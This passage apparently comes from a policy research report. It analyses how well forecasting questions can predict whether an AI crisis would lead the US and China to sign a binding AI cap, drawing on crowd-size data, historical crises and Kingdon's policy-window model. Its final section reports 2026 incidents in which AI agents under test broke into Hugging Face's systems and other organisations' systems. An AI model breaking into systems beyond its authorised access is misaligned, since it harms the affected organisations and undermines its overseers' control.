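| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

Most of the improvement came before the tenth forecaster. Some of it may have come from news, since later forecasters knew more. A comparison across 626 questions suggested that doubling the crowd lowered the score by 0.012, but the 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002. Rethink Priorities' analyst concluded that he would trust a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from 30.

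By that standard, the TikTok pair nearly had enough forecasters, with eleven, but the extinction market had only two traders. The median forecast moved by an average of 12 percentage points as a question went from two forecasters to four, and by 7 points as it went from 16 to 32. Forecasts near zero have less room to move, but an 8-point gap between conditional forecasts from a handful of people could easily disappear when a few more join.

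These results come from questions that resolved within a year. A treaty question with a deadline in 2031 is harder to judge, and there is much less evidence on how well people answer such questions.

### How accurate distant forecasts are

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. On which states would declare themselves nuclear powers, specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for non-specialists (lower is better). On changes to national borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092), and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast as it did for proliferation as the forecasts looked further ahead.

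So long-range political forecasts can be informative. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and have known causes, to give the forecasters a fair chance. A treaty signed in the shock after a disaster would be much harder to forecast. The samples were also tiny, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three states on the list became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea).

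The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The proliferation specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. So few events decide the scores that one more can change who is judged to forecast well.

Long-range forecasters also tend to expect too much to happen. Rethink Priorities found this on both Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions, and the bias grew with the time to resolution. Only 1,369 of the 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts had horizons longer than five years. A straight line fitted to those would correct a 30% forecast to 15%, but it would also correct a 10% forecast to a negative number, so it shows the direction of the error better than its size. If forecasters overestimate both branches of a conditional pair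 by similar amounts, the gap between them may still be roughly right.

Market prices can also be too high because betting against an unlikely treaty ties up money. The cost of tying it up grows with time, which pushes the prices of distant events towards 50%. Maresca reports that Page and Clemen found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points for distant events in a study of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former prediction market. A bias of that size would roughly double or triple the price of an event with a true probability of 5%.

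Maresca thinks such estimates may be too large, because people also know less about distant events. He ran simulated markets with AI traders, holding the available information constant while lengthening the wait from four days to two years. The longer wait produced a bias of only 0.72 points. But AI traders may be more patient or more rational than people, and they still put only 17% of their wealth into the two-year markets, compared with 75% in the four-day ones.

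Checking the older record more thoroughly has been hard. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for studies of how accurate past long-range forecasts had been and found only a few, all with serious limitations. It also had trouble learning much from a follow-up study it commissioned.

### Why one crisis proves so little

Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of a treaty after a crisis and another gives 10%. A treaty after the first crisis would favor the first forecaster by a factor of three (0.30/0.10), while no treaty would favor the second by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.90/0.70). Both forecasters consider no treaty more likely, so the most likely outcome would hardly help anyone choose between their forecasts.

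It would take about 20 independent crises to tell the two views apart with reasonable confidence. If each crisis has a chance p of leading to a treaty, the chance of exactly k treaties in 20 crises is

[20! / (k! × (20 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ.

The average number would be six if the true chance is 30% and two if it is 10%. A sensible rule is to believe the first forecaster if there are at least four treaties. Adding up the probabilities on each side of that line gives:

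| | True chance 10% | True chance 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 treaties | 87% | 11% |
| 4 or more treaties | 13% | 89% |

The rule picks the right forecaster a little under 90% of the time. With five crises, even the best rule of this kind would pick the wrong one about 29% of the time. If each five-year period has a 5% chance of a crisis, it would take around 2,000 years for 20 crises to occur.

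A platform could try to get more data from one crisis by asking 20 questions about it, such as whether different pairs of states will sign, what the treaty will cover and whether the signatures will come by 2030 or 2031. But the same disaster, the same leaders and the same rivalry would influence all the answers. If r is the average correlation between the outcomes, n questions provide roughly as much information as

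n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent ones. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Rethink Priorities points to the same problem in long-range forecasts generally, since the pandemic probably affected many predictions that people had made in 2015.

If no crisis occurs, the platform scores only the forecasts that were conditional on no crisis. Those scores would show how well people forecast treaties in the absence of a crisis, but they wouldn't test the hunch about crises.

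### The case for unconditional questions

An unconditional treaty question avoids annulment, so every forecaster gets a score by a known date. If the platform asks about several dates, some scores can arrive early. In Metaculus's series on whether both countries will be party to an AI treaty, the 2025 question has already resolved No, and the community earned 98.2 of a possible 100 Baseline points. A constant forecast of about 1% would have earned the same. But it was easy to forecast that there would be no treaty within ten months, so the high score is little evidence of how good the forecasts for 2030 or 2040 are.

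The more important advantage is that an unconditional forecast can change in response to events. Economists use *event studies* to estimate how news affected a company's share price, and the method also works for forecasts. They choose a short window around the news, estimate how the price would have moved without it, and subtract that from the actual movement. They then compare the remainder with how much the price usually varies.

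A treaty forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as the deadline approaches. If the monthly chance of an agreement is constant, a 9% forecast with 30 months left should lose about 0.3 points in the next month. The loss is negligible over four days but reaches 1.7 points over six months, so a forecast still at 9% after six months would imply that the monthly chance of an agreement had risen.

Suppose also that the forecast typically moves by 0.4 percentage points a day for no obvious reason. If the daily movements are independent, the typical movement over four days is 0.4 × √4, or 0.8 points. A rise from 9% to 12% in the four days after an AI disaster would be nearly four times that, so chance alone probably wouldn't explain it.

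Event studies can also use incidents that fall short of a conditional question's trigger. A disaster that killed 40 people would be too small to trigger the model question's crisis branch, but an unconditional treaty forecast could still change in response. Researchers could average the changes after several incidents, which would give them more data than one crisis every few decades.

This depends on people returning to update their forecasts. Metaculus's community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent entries, so it will barely move if only three of 26 forecasters come back that week. An active market can respond much faster. In an experiment in *PSA predictions markets often have very low liquidity*, the writer pushed a Manifold market from 4% to 95%, and other traders brought it back to 4% within 40 minutes. That market had 78 traders, far more than any of the Manifold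 markets in the table above. The writer warns that subtler manipulation might have lasted longer.

### What the movement cannot show

A change in the forecast after a crisis comes too late to help a foreign ministry decide whether to draft a treaty beforehand. Before the crisis, the ministry has only the unconditional forecast, which doesn't show whether people expect a crisis to change the chance that states sign binding limits.

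The movement also includes the effects of other news. If a power grid fails on Monday and the two presidents hold a summit on Wednesday, traders will respond to both. A shorter window helps, but governments may take months to decide how to react to a disaster. Over 90 days, the usual movement in the earlier example would be 0.4 × √90, or 3.8 points, and a 3-point effect would be indistinguishable from it.

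Traders' reaction to one kind of crisis is also weak evidence of how they would react to another. They might give a treaty better odds after an AI accident at a hospital, which threatens nobody's military position, and worse odds after an AI-driven cyberattack that one country blames on the other. A conditional question can cover either event before it happens.

The two kinds of question can also check each other. Once a crisis has met the trigger, the unconditional forecast and the forecast conditional on a crisis estimate the same probability, provided that their outcomes and deadlines match. If people had given a treaty a 30% chance after a crisis, and the unconditional forecast was only 12% a week after one, either the crisis was milder than they had imagined or they had misjudged how they would react. This comparison would take days instead of years, but it would test only how well forecasters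 had predicted their own later opinions, which may also be wrong.

### Paying for more forecasts

A sponsor can subsidise a market by adding money that traders can win. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains that heavy past trading does not make a yes-or-no market deeper, because the earlier buyers' shares are already locked in. Users can deepen it by adding play money to its pool, which lets people make larger bets without moving the price as much. But even with such a subsidy, the bettor's return on each 20-cent share would still be half a cent.

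Paying interest on bets addresses that more directly. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. In Maresca's simulation, interest raised the share of wealth that traders put into two-year markets from 17% to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. If a platform paid 4% a year, the bettor would earn what the bond pays plus the half cent.

However, the platforms calculate interest on a bet's current value. If a trader buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, interest accrues on $250 instead of $500. Some traders will also compare the bet with the stock market, which usually pays more than a bond. When Maresca wrote, no market lasting more than a year and a half with interest throughout had resolved, so the simulation is the best evidence available.

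Researchers can avoid the betting problem by paying people for their time, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. Its conditional-trees study had only eight people making conditional forecasts, but it got answers to dozens of questions that a market might have ignored. A panel of ten or fifteen would bring most of the benefit of a larger crowd, according to Rethink Priorities' figures. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* suggests considering a large crowd even when a small group of accomplished forecasters is available.

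Paying forecasters a wage gets them to answer, but it doesn't reward accuracy on a branch that will probably never resolve. Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists methods to "incentivize truthful long-run forecasts" among its areas of research. Paid panels currently look like the most practical way to get a reasonable number of considered forecasts on whether a crisis would lead to a treaty, even if nobody can score most of them.

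### Nearer outcomes and linked markets

Question writers could replace the treaty with an outcome that is more likely soon after a crisis, such as the opening of formal talks, because a more common outcome is easier to learn about. Distinguishing a 60% chance of talks from a 20% chance would take about eight crises, with roughly the same average error as the earlier rule had with twenty.

The difficulty is getting from talks back to a treaty. If a treaty is impossible without talks, then

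P(treaty | crisis) = P(talks | crisis) × P(treaty | talks and crisis).

The proxy question provides evidence only on the first factor. American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but made no joint technical commitments, so talks can evidently begin when a treaty is still far off.

Nearer outcomes don't necessarily attract traders either. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) asks whether the two governments will commit to a common technical test for AI safety by the end of 2027. An automated system wrote the question from a research paper and estimated the chance at 7%. The market showed 25%, but nobody had traded on it.

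Linked markets, such as the four-share market described earlier, could make better use of the available traders, because the conditional forecast can draw on trades by people who bet only on the treaty or only on the crisis. These markets can also return traders' money early. In an example from *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, a trader puts €75 into a linked market, sells after the price has risen, and immediately gets the whole €75 back, while keeping shares that pay €25 if the condition occurs.

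That would help people who trade on changing opinions about a crisis. Someone who buys and waits would still tie up their money, and their profit would still depend on an event with a 5% chance.

### AI forecasters

AI systems don't have to weigh a bet against the return on a bond, and they can answer a thousand conditional questions for little money. They are also fairly good at ordinary forecasting. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of yes-or-no questions about future events. On 1,610 harder questions from an active prediction market, it was slightly less accurate than the market price.

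More recent work suggests that stronger models forecast better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at FutureSearch had AI agents write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. Forecasting agents using Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.179 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate test, breaking questions into parts improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. That is encouraging for forecasts about treaties, which require thinking separately about a crisis, talks and signatures. Models have also improved since then.

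Accuracy depends on the subject, though. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news improved their forecasts in some fields and worsened them in others. The models sometimes put too much weight on rumours or recent events, or strayed from a question's definitions. Rumours would be common in the days after an AI disaster, and a treaty forecast can depend on the difference between a signature and a binding commitment.

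Forecasts made by AI also contradict one another. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, asked a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 about events and their opposites, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. The sums typically missed 100% by roughly 20 points (an average squared error of 0.047), which is as large as the gap between the 2023 workshop's two conditional forecasts. They then trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning on related questions and reconcile the answers. This cut that squared error by 89% and improved the Brier score by 9%.

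Yuan and colleagues tested whether forecasts were consistent across opposites, across sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and across chains in which one event implies the next. They did not test whether conditional forecasts were consistent with unconditional ones. There also seems to be no published test of how accurate AI systems are on resolved conditional questions about policy. Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. When Yuan and colleagues asked an AI model to reconcile the forecasts without training it for the task, it removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

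Their method also shows the limit of using AI to fill the gap. They generated many extra questions but measured accuracy only on the original ones, because only those had observed outcomes. Likewise, a thousand AI forecasts about treaties after a crisis could not be tested until that crisis happened, and forecasts from one model would probably share the same mistakes.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model's training data may include the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. This makes it hard to test the models on past disasters. For example, the training data of a model used in 2026 almost certainly include accounts of how governments responded to the Chernobyl accident, so a correct answer about that response would show little about the model's ability to forecast the response to a new crisis.

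## How often past crises led to binding agreements

Forecasters facing a new kind of event usually start from a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. They take the share of those cases in which the outcome happened as a starting probability, then adjust it for what is different this time. The model question asks whether the United States and China would both sign a cap on AI after a serious AI crisis. The natural reference class for it is crises in other fields that alarmed several governments at once.

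The table lists ten crises. Six come up often in writing about AI governance. The other four are a warehouse fire near Basel that washed chemicals into the Rhine, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, the SARS outbreak and the West African Ebola epidemic. Each delay is the time from the start of the crisis to the day governments signed or adopted the agreement.

| Crisis | Main international response | Delay | Binding? | Limited an activity? |
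|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 10 months | Yes | Yes, nuclear tests except underground |
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews | 3 years | No | No |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 months | Yes | Yes, production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | Yes | No |
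| Basel chemical fire, 1986 | Convention on industrial accidents | 5 years | Yes | No |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Convention on oil spill preparedness | 20 months | Yes | No |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations | 2 years | Yes | No |
| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | Action plan on nuclear safety | 6 months | No | No |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | No new agreement | | No | No |
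| COVID-19, 2020 | Amended health regulations, then the Pandemic Agreement | 4 and 5 years | Regulations yes, agreement not yet | No |

Chernobyl is the usual example of a disaster that produced treaties quickly. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted it two days later, only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. By 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had adopted two binding conventions, neither of which restricts how anyone builds or runs a reactor. One requires states to warn others about accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how states will help each other afterwards.

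The agreements that followed the fire and the oil spill both commit states to prepare for accidents. PreventionWeb's *Convention on the transboundary effects of industrial accidents* describes duties to prevent accidents, prepare for them and inform the public. The 1990 oil spill convention covers training, equipment and mutual help, among other things, and 73 states had ratified it by 2003, according to LegaCarta's *International Convention on Oil Pollution Preparedness, Response and Co-operation*. Governments seem much more willing to make promises like these than to limit the activities that cause accidents.

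### The pandemic agreement

COVID-19 is the hardest case to classify because the resulting agreement does not bind anyone yet. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025, and WHO calls it legally binding. But to get the votes, governments postponed an annex on how they will share samples and genetic data from new pathogens and what they will get in return. They cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex (Deutschlandfunk, *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo*, 2026).

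WHO member states missed their first deadline, in May 2026, for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Three more rounds will take place before then, in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

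The dispute is mostly between richer and poorer countries. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains that poorer countries, which waited for vaccines while others bought several times what they needed, want a guaranteed share of vaccines in exchange for their pathogen data. Richer countries have accepted that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they don't want conditions attached to the data because they say these would slow research. The United States has left WHO, takes no part in the talks, and is signing deals with individual countries instead. Some of these deals trade pathogen data for health aid.

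The word "signed" in the headline is wrong, because governments have only adopted the text. None has signed it nearly seven years after the pandemic began, so a forecasting question that required signatures would not yet have resolved yes. COVID-19 counts as having a binding response only because governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. The amendments bind every WHO member that did not reject them, and the United States rejected them.

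### From seven in ten to none

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success.

| Definition of success | Crises | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any binding agreement, however late | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Any binding agreement within three years | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| A binding limit on some related activity | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| A binding limit on the activity behind the crisis | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| A binding limit that China joined within three years | 0 of 10 | 0% |

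The two limits are the test ban and the Montreal Protocol. The fourth row excludes the test ban because the Cuban crisis was about where the Soviet Union put its missiles, and the treaty did not restrict either side's missile deployments. China signed neither treaty. It denounced the test ban but joined the Montreal Protocol by accession in 1991. The last row is a slightly unfair comparison, because the Soviet Union, not China, was one of the two leading powers in 1963 and 1987, and it signed both treaties.

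A rule on oil tanker design could arguably count as a third limit. In March 1992, just under three years after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, governments amended the main treaty on pollution from ships to require double hulls or an equivalent design on new oil tankers. The amendment banned a type of ship but did not limit the number of tankers or how much oil they carried, so it was closer to a safety standard than to the cap in the model question.

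None of these rates is precise, because there are so few cases. If the ten crises were a random sample, two successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for the true rate. If the true rate were 20%, ten cases would produce no successes about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the zero in the last row does not show that a treaty is impossible.

### Starting from famous treaties

The ten crises are not a random sample. The Basel fire and the *Exxon Valdez* are in the table because a treaty followed each of them, and people would probably mention Chernobyl less often if no treaty had followed it. Matejova's *Silver Linings* traces institutional change after three oil spills that she describes as among the most impactful in recent history. Cases chosen this way are good for learning how a disaster leads to change, but they can't show how often that happens.

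A forecaster needs P(T | C), the chance that a crisis leads to a treaty. Starting from treaties and looking for earlier crises gives an estimate of P(C | T), the chance that a crisis came before a given treaty. The two can differ greatly. Suppose there have been 200 serious crises and ten treaties that set limits, and eight of those treaties followed a crisis. P(C | T) is then 80%, but P(T | C) is only 4%.

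The crises missing from discussions of warning shots are mostly failures, meaning that no binding agreement soon followed. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, far more than died in the short term at Chernobyl. Governments did not adopt a convention on major industrial accidents through the International Labour Organization until 1993. Bhopal is rarely mentioned in these discussions, and it would count as a failure on any version of the question with a three-year deadline.

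If people remember every crisis that led to a limit but only half of those that didn't, there were 16 failures rather than the eight in the table, and the rate falls from 20% to 11% (2/18). If they remember only one failure in five, it falls to about 5% (2/42). Nobody knows the right fraction, but correcting for forgotten failures almost certainly lowers the rate.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are also omitted, although they did lead to binding rules. Seventeen days later, the UN Security Council ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Such resolutions bind states without a signed treaty, and China and the United States can each veto them. A similar resolution on AI would bind both countries but would not count under the model question, which requires signatures.

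A list of crises also leaves out agreements that states reached without one. States agreed to keep Antarctica demilitarised in 1959 and to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967, though no disaster in either place had forced them to. Estimating from history how the probability of a binding agreement differs with and without a crisis would require counting treaties from quiet periods too.

### Studies that compare places with and without disasters

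No dataset seems to cover all serious crises and record which led to treaties. The closest quantitative work is on national policy, and it provides little evidence that disasters produce reform.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries and found that those that suffered more frequent or more severe floods, storms and other hazards than usual in 2007–2011 did not make more progress in reducing disaster risk in the years that followed. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Progress was measured using governments' own scores, from 1 to 5, on 22 measures such as early warning systems between 2007 and 2015.

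In the same data, 63 of the 85 countries reported some improvement, and countries with fewer or milder disasters improved at least as much as those that had just had a bad one. Looking only at the badly hit countries would therefore show plenty of reform and could make the disasters seem responsible for it. However, the governments scored themselves, and floods are familiar events that may not shock anyone into rethinking policy.

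*The Impact of Climate Disasters on Climate Action* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2025) treats 1990 as a shock for four Western European countries. That year, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands each had a number of climate-related disasters more than four standard deviations above its own average. Over the next ten years, they passed about 0.3 fewer laws each to cut greenhouse gas emissions than the comparison countries did. The comparison countries began passing such laws in 1990, and the four did not start until 1997.

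That is a difference of about one law across all four countries, which is weak evidence that storms prevent climate laws. The 1990 storms also did serious damage in some of the comparison countries, including Britain and Germany. Galanis and colleagues suggest an explanation that is more useful than the estimate. After a disaster, a government can spend money on protection, which helps its own citizens soon, or on cutting emissions, which helps only if other countries do the same. The same choice would arise after an AI-driven cyberattack, when better defences would be quicker to arrange than a treaty with China.

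The evidence on treaties themselves is more encouraging, but it comes from shared rivers. Higher temperatures and lower rainfall have made governments more likely to sign agreements on managing shared rivers. By one estimate, each degree of warming between 1961–1975 and 1993–2007 raised the likelihood of signing by 16.6%. These governments were neighbours who already shared a resource and faced slow pressure, a very different situation from a sudden crisis between rivals.

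### Windows and prepared proposals

In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon developed a model of American policymaking that helps explain why only some shocks change policy. In his model, a *policy window* opens, usually briefly, when people see a problem as urgent, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable. "Policy entrepreneurs" who have been waiting with a proposal can then push it through. A crisis can by itself make a problem seem urgent, and it may help with the politics, but it doesn't provide a workable solution.

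Both limits in the table fit this model well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, four years before the Cuban crisis. Governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, and already planned to negotiate a protocol on the chemicals responsible. The American company DuPont, a major producer of those chemicals, dropped its opposition to limits in 1986, when it expected it could sell substitutes.

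The model also fits Chernobyl and helps explain why that disaster didn't lead to limits. The IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, and diplomats turned these into the two conventions. There was no comparable draft of a treaty limiting reactors, and many of the negotiating states wanted to keep building them.

People who have applied the model to international crises pick out five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

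- An established institution can bring the parties together and draft a text.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests point the same way.
- A solution is already available.

Chernobyl met all five, at least for notification and assistance. Three Mile Island released little radiation and exposed regulatory gaps that the United States could fix by itself. During COVID-19, an institution existed and the harm was worldwide, but governments disagreed about the virus's origin and competed for vaccines.

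These conditions are sensible, but it is easy to make five conditions fit ten cases after the fact. Five yes-or-no conditions have 32 possible combinations, more than three times the number of crises in the table. The condition that "interests point the same way" is also close to saying that governments will agree when they want to. The ozone case fits the second condition less well than people tend to assume, because scientists were still gathering the decisive evidence on what caused the hole when governments signed the protocol in September 1987.

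Some effects of a crisis also appear only after a forecasting question has closed. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect each other's plants. It led to no treaty, but it became the model for a worldwide association of operators after Chernobyl. The Cuban crisis likewise helped start a series of agreements that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. A question with a three-year window would have included the test ban but neither of these later agreements.

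### The argument that warning shots change little

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that now campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, thinks people should expect much less from a crisis. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) treats COVID-19 as a practice run. In early 2021 he was telling people who worried about AI to try to get governments to act sensibly on biological risks. His test case was *gain-of-function* research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or deadly.

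Restricting this research should have been far easier than restricting AI. Governments often fund it themselves, and he describes the interest behind it as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". AI companies have very strong commercial reasons to continue, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract than the argument that a virus could, especially during a pandemic. Yet he wrote that, after a disaster that killed millions, the effort to restrict the research had achieved "approximately nothing". Anyone who expects governments to do better after an AI crisis therefore has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence by then.

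Readers who replied to Soares cited cases where governments acted strongly, including the response to the 2001 attacks, the repair of computers before the year 2000, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. One reader argued that COVID-19 is only one data point, because a government can handle a harder problem well and an easier one badly. Another had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and found that policy surprisingly easy to influence.

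The counterexamples show that governments can spend money and change their own systems quickly. They are weaker evidence about treaties between rivals. Nunn-Lugar is the closest to such a treaty, but Russia was weak and accepting American money, and China would not be in that position if it agreed to a cap on AI.

Events since 2022 have also weakened the original example somewhat. In May 2025 President Trump paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until his government had written a stricter policy. Soares had said this sort of restriction was out of reach, though it came five years after the pandemic began and applied only to one country's funding. Scientists had not settled the origin of the virus, but the administration blamed a laboratory, which suggests that leaders' belief that they know the cause can be enough to change domestic policy.

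Soares's view and Kingdon's model both imply that a crisis without preparation will achieve little, but they differ on whether preparation is likely to work. One forecaster in the warning-shot debate quickly estimated a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready and a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to carry it out. Multiplying these gives a 17.5% chance that a warning shot would lead governments to adopt a prepared plan. This is close to the 20% from the table, but both numbers are so rough that the match could be a coincidence. The same forecaster gave such a plan only a 5% chance of changing whether AI ends in catastrophe.

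### Conditions specific to AI

Researchers who favour a halt to frontier AI development have proposed a more detailed test for warning shots. The event must be likely and come early enough for governments to respond. It must also be sudden and surprising, and make a strong impression. People must see AI as the cause, turn against AI development as a result, and have a policy ready to adopt. The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that meets the test.

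Two of these conditions add to the historical list: surprise and disruption to people's own lives. Cyberattacks have been getting worse for years, so another bad one might not surprise people. People also notice an attack more when it changes their own lives. In 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down fuel deliveries to the south-eastern United States, and the queues for petrol got the White House's attention. A 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours was technically more sophisticated, but it made little lasting impression outside the security world.

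The other is what the researchers call backlash, meaning hostility to further AI development. An AI disaster could easily lead to calls for more AI, whereas after most disasters nobody proposes more of whatever caused them. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, governments would want AI to help find a vaccine. If AI agents broke into a power grid, governments would want AI to find the remaining vulnerabilities. A military success with AI could reduce the chances of a treaty even more, because it would show every other government the advantage it could gain from AI.

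Attribution would also be harder than it was with radiation. If the deaths were scattered across many hospitals, much of the public might have lost interest by the time investigators connected them.

A reply from August 2026 argues that this comparison uses the wrong reference class. On this view, politicians could wait to act after most disasters because their own lives were not at risk. An AI disaster could kill everyone, including them, so once they understood this they would treat AI as they would a possible war. The reply proposes nuclear weapons as a better comparison, since governments grasped the danger quickly, and the United States and the Soviet Union both said after the Second World War that they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

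The nuclear comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't support much optimism about a short deadline. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the terms of disarmament in 1946, and their first major limit, the test ban, came 18 years after Hiroshima. By then each had thousands of warheads, and they had just come close to using them. The case still supports the reply's claim that leaders behave differently when they are personally in danger. It is also one of only two crises in the table that led to limits.

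### A starting probability for the model question

The 20% rate for binding limits is the best place to start, since the model question requires a cap. Allowing for forgotten failures lowers it to between 5% and 11%. It should fall further because two particular rivals must both sign, and they must limit AI itself rather than a related activity. The model question's trigger is also milder than most of the crises in the table. A reasonable starting probability for a US-China cap after a crisis is about 5%, and anything from 2% to 10% would be defensible.

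This is lower than the unconditional 9% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave in June 2026 to a US-China agreement limiting frontier AI before 2029. An unconditional forecast must lie between the forecasts with and without a crisis. If both numbers applied to the same outcome and dates, a treaty would therefore be more likely without a crisis than with one, and most of the foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected the opposite. Part of the difference must come from the Metaculus question's looser criteria. The rest may be because the forecasters are too optimistic, or because they expect governments to take AI more seriously than they took the hazards in the table.

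Extra conditions should move the 5% up or down. The directions below are judgements from a handful of cases.

| If the crisis or its setting has this feature | Any binding agreement | A binding cap | Most relevant cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm reaches both countries | More likely | Slightly more likely | Chernobyl, against Three Mile Island |
| Independent investigators clearly identify AI as the cause | More likely | Slightly more likely | Chernobyl, against COVID-19 |
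| One government blames the other | Less likely | Much less likely | COVID-19 |
| Negotiators already have a draft cap | More likely | Much more likely | Test ban, Montreal Protocol |
| Each side can check the other's compliance | Slightly more likely | Much more likely | Test ban |
| Companies can adapt at a tolerable cost | Slightly more likely | More likely | Montreal Protocol |

Clear attribution and cross-border harm, the factors that get the most attention, predict an agreement of some kind better than they predict a cap. Chernobyl had both, and it led to duties to warn and assist rather than a cap. The test ban shows why verification matters. It covered explosions in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. AI training takes place inside buildings, so without an accepted way to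 monitor computing power, a cap would face the same difficulty as a ban on underground tests.

A forecaster can apply these adjustments by multiplying the odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. If an existing draft tripled the odds, they would become 3 to 19, a chance of about 14%. If the two governments also blamed each other, and that halved the odds, the chance would fall to about 7%. These multipliers are only illustrations, and multiplying several together would exaggerate the total effect because the conditions overlap. For example, two governments that already have a draft cap have probably discussed how to check it.

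Only the first three features depend on the crisis itself, so only those belong in the "if" clause of a conditional question. Question writers should add them sparingly, because each one makes it more likely that the condition is never met and the question is annulled. Forecasters can observe the other three before a crisis. If American and Chinese negotiators produced a draft cap or agreed on a way to monitor data centres next year, forecasters should immediately raise their probability that a crisis would lead to binding limits.

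## What the AI incidents and capability milestones of 2026 led to

In the second half of 2026, events like those in these questions began to happen, though on a small scale. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. Another incident involved an AI agent's access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, the highest in its safety policy.

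These months only partly test whether a crisis leads states to accept limits, because the harm was small and by early December governments had had less than five months to respond to the July break-in. Each step they did take can still be compared with the outcome in the model question, a legally binding cap on AI that both the United States and China sign.

### Whether a trigger occurred

The same few months contain a trigger under some definitions and none under others.

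| Definition of the trigger | Met by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| LEAP and the model question: 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | No |
| 2023 workshop: a disaster that draws public concern from a senior official of a permanent Security Council member | Doubtful |
| A leading developer announces that a model has reached the highest danger level in its safety policy | Yes, on 1 September |
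| Warning shot: an event that makes a larger future danger plain to governments or the public | Probably |

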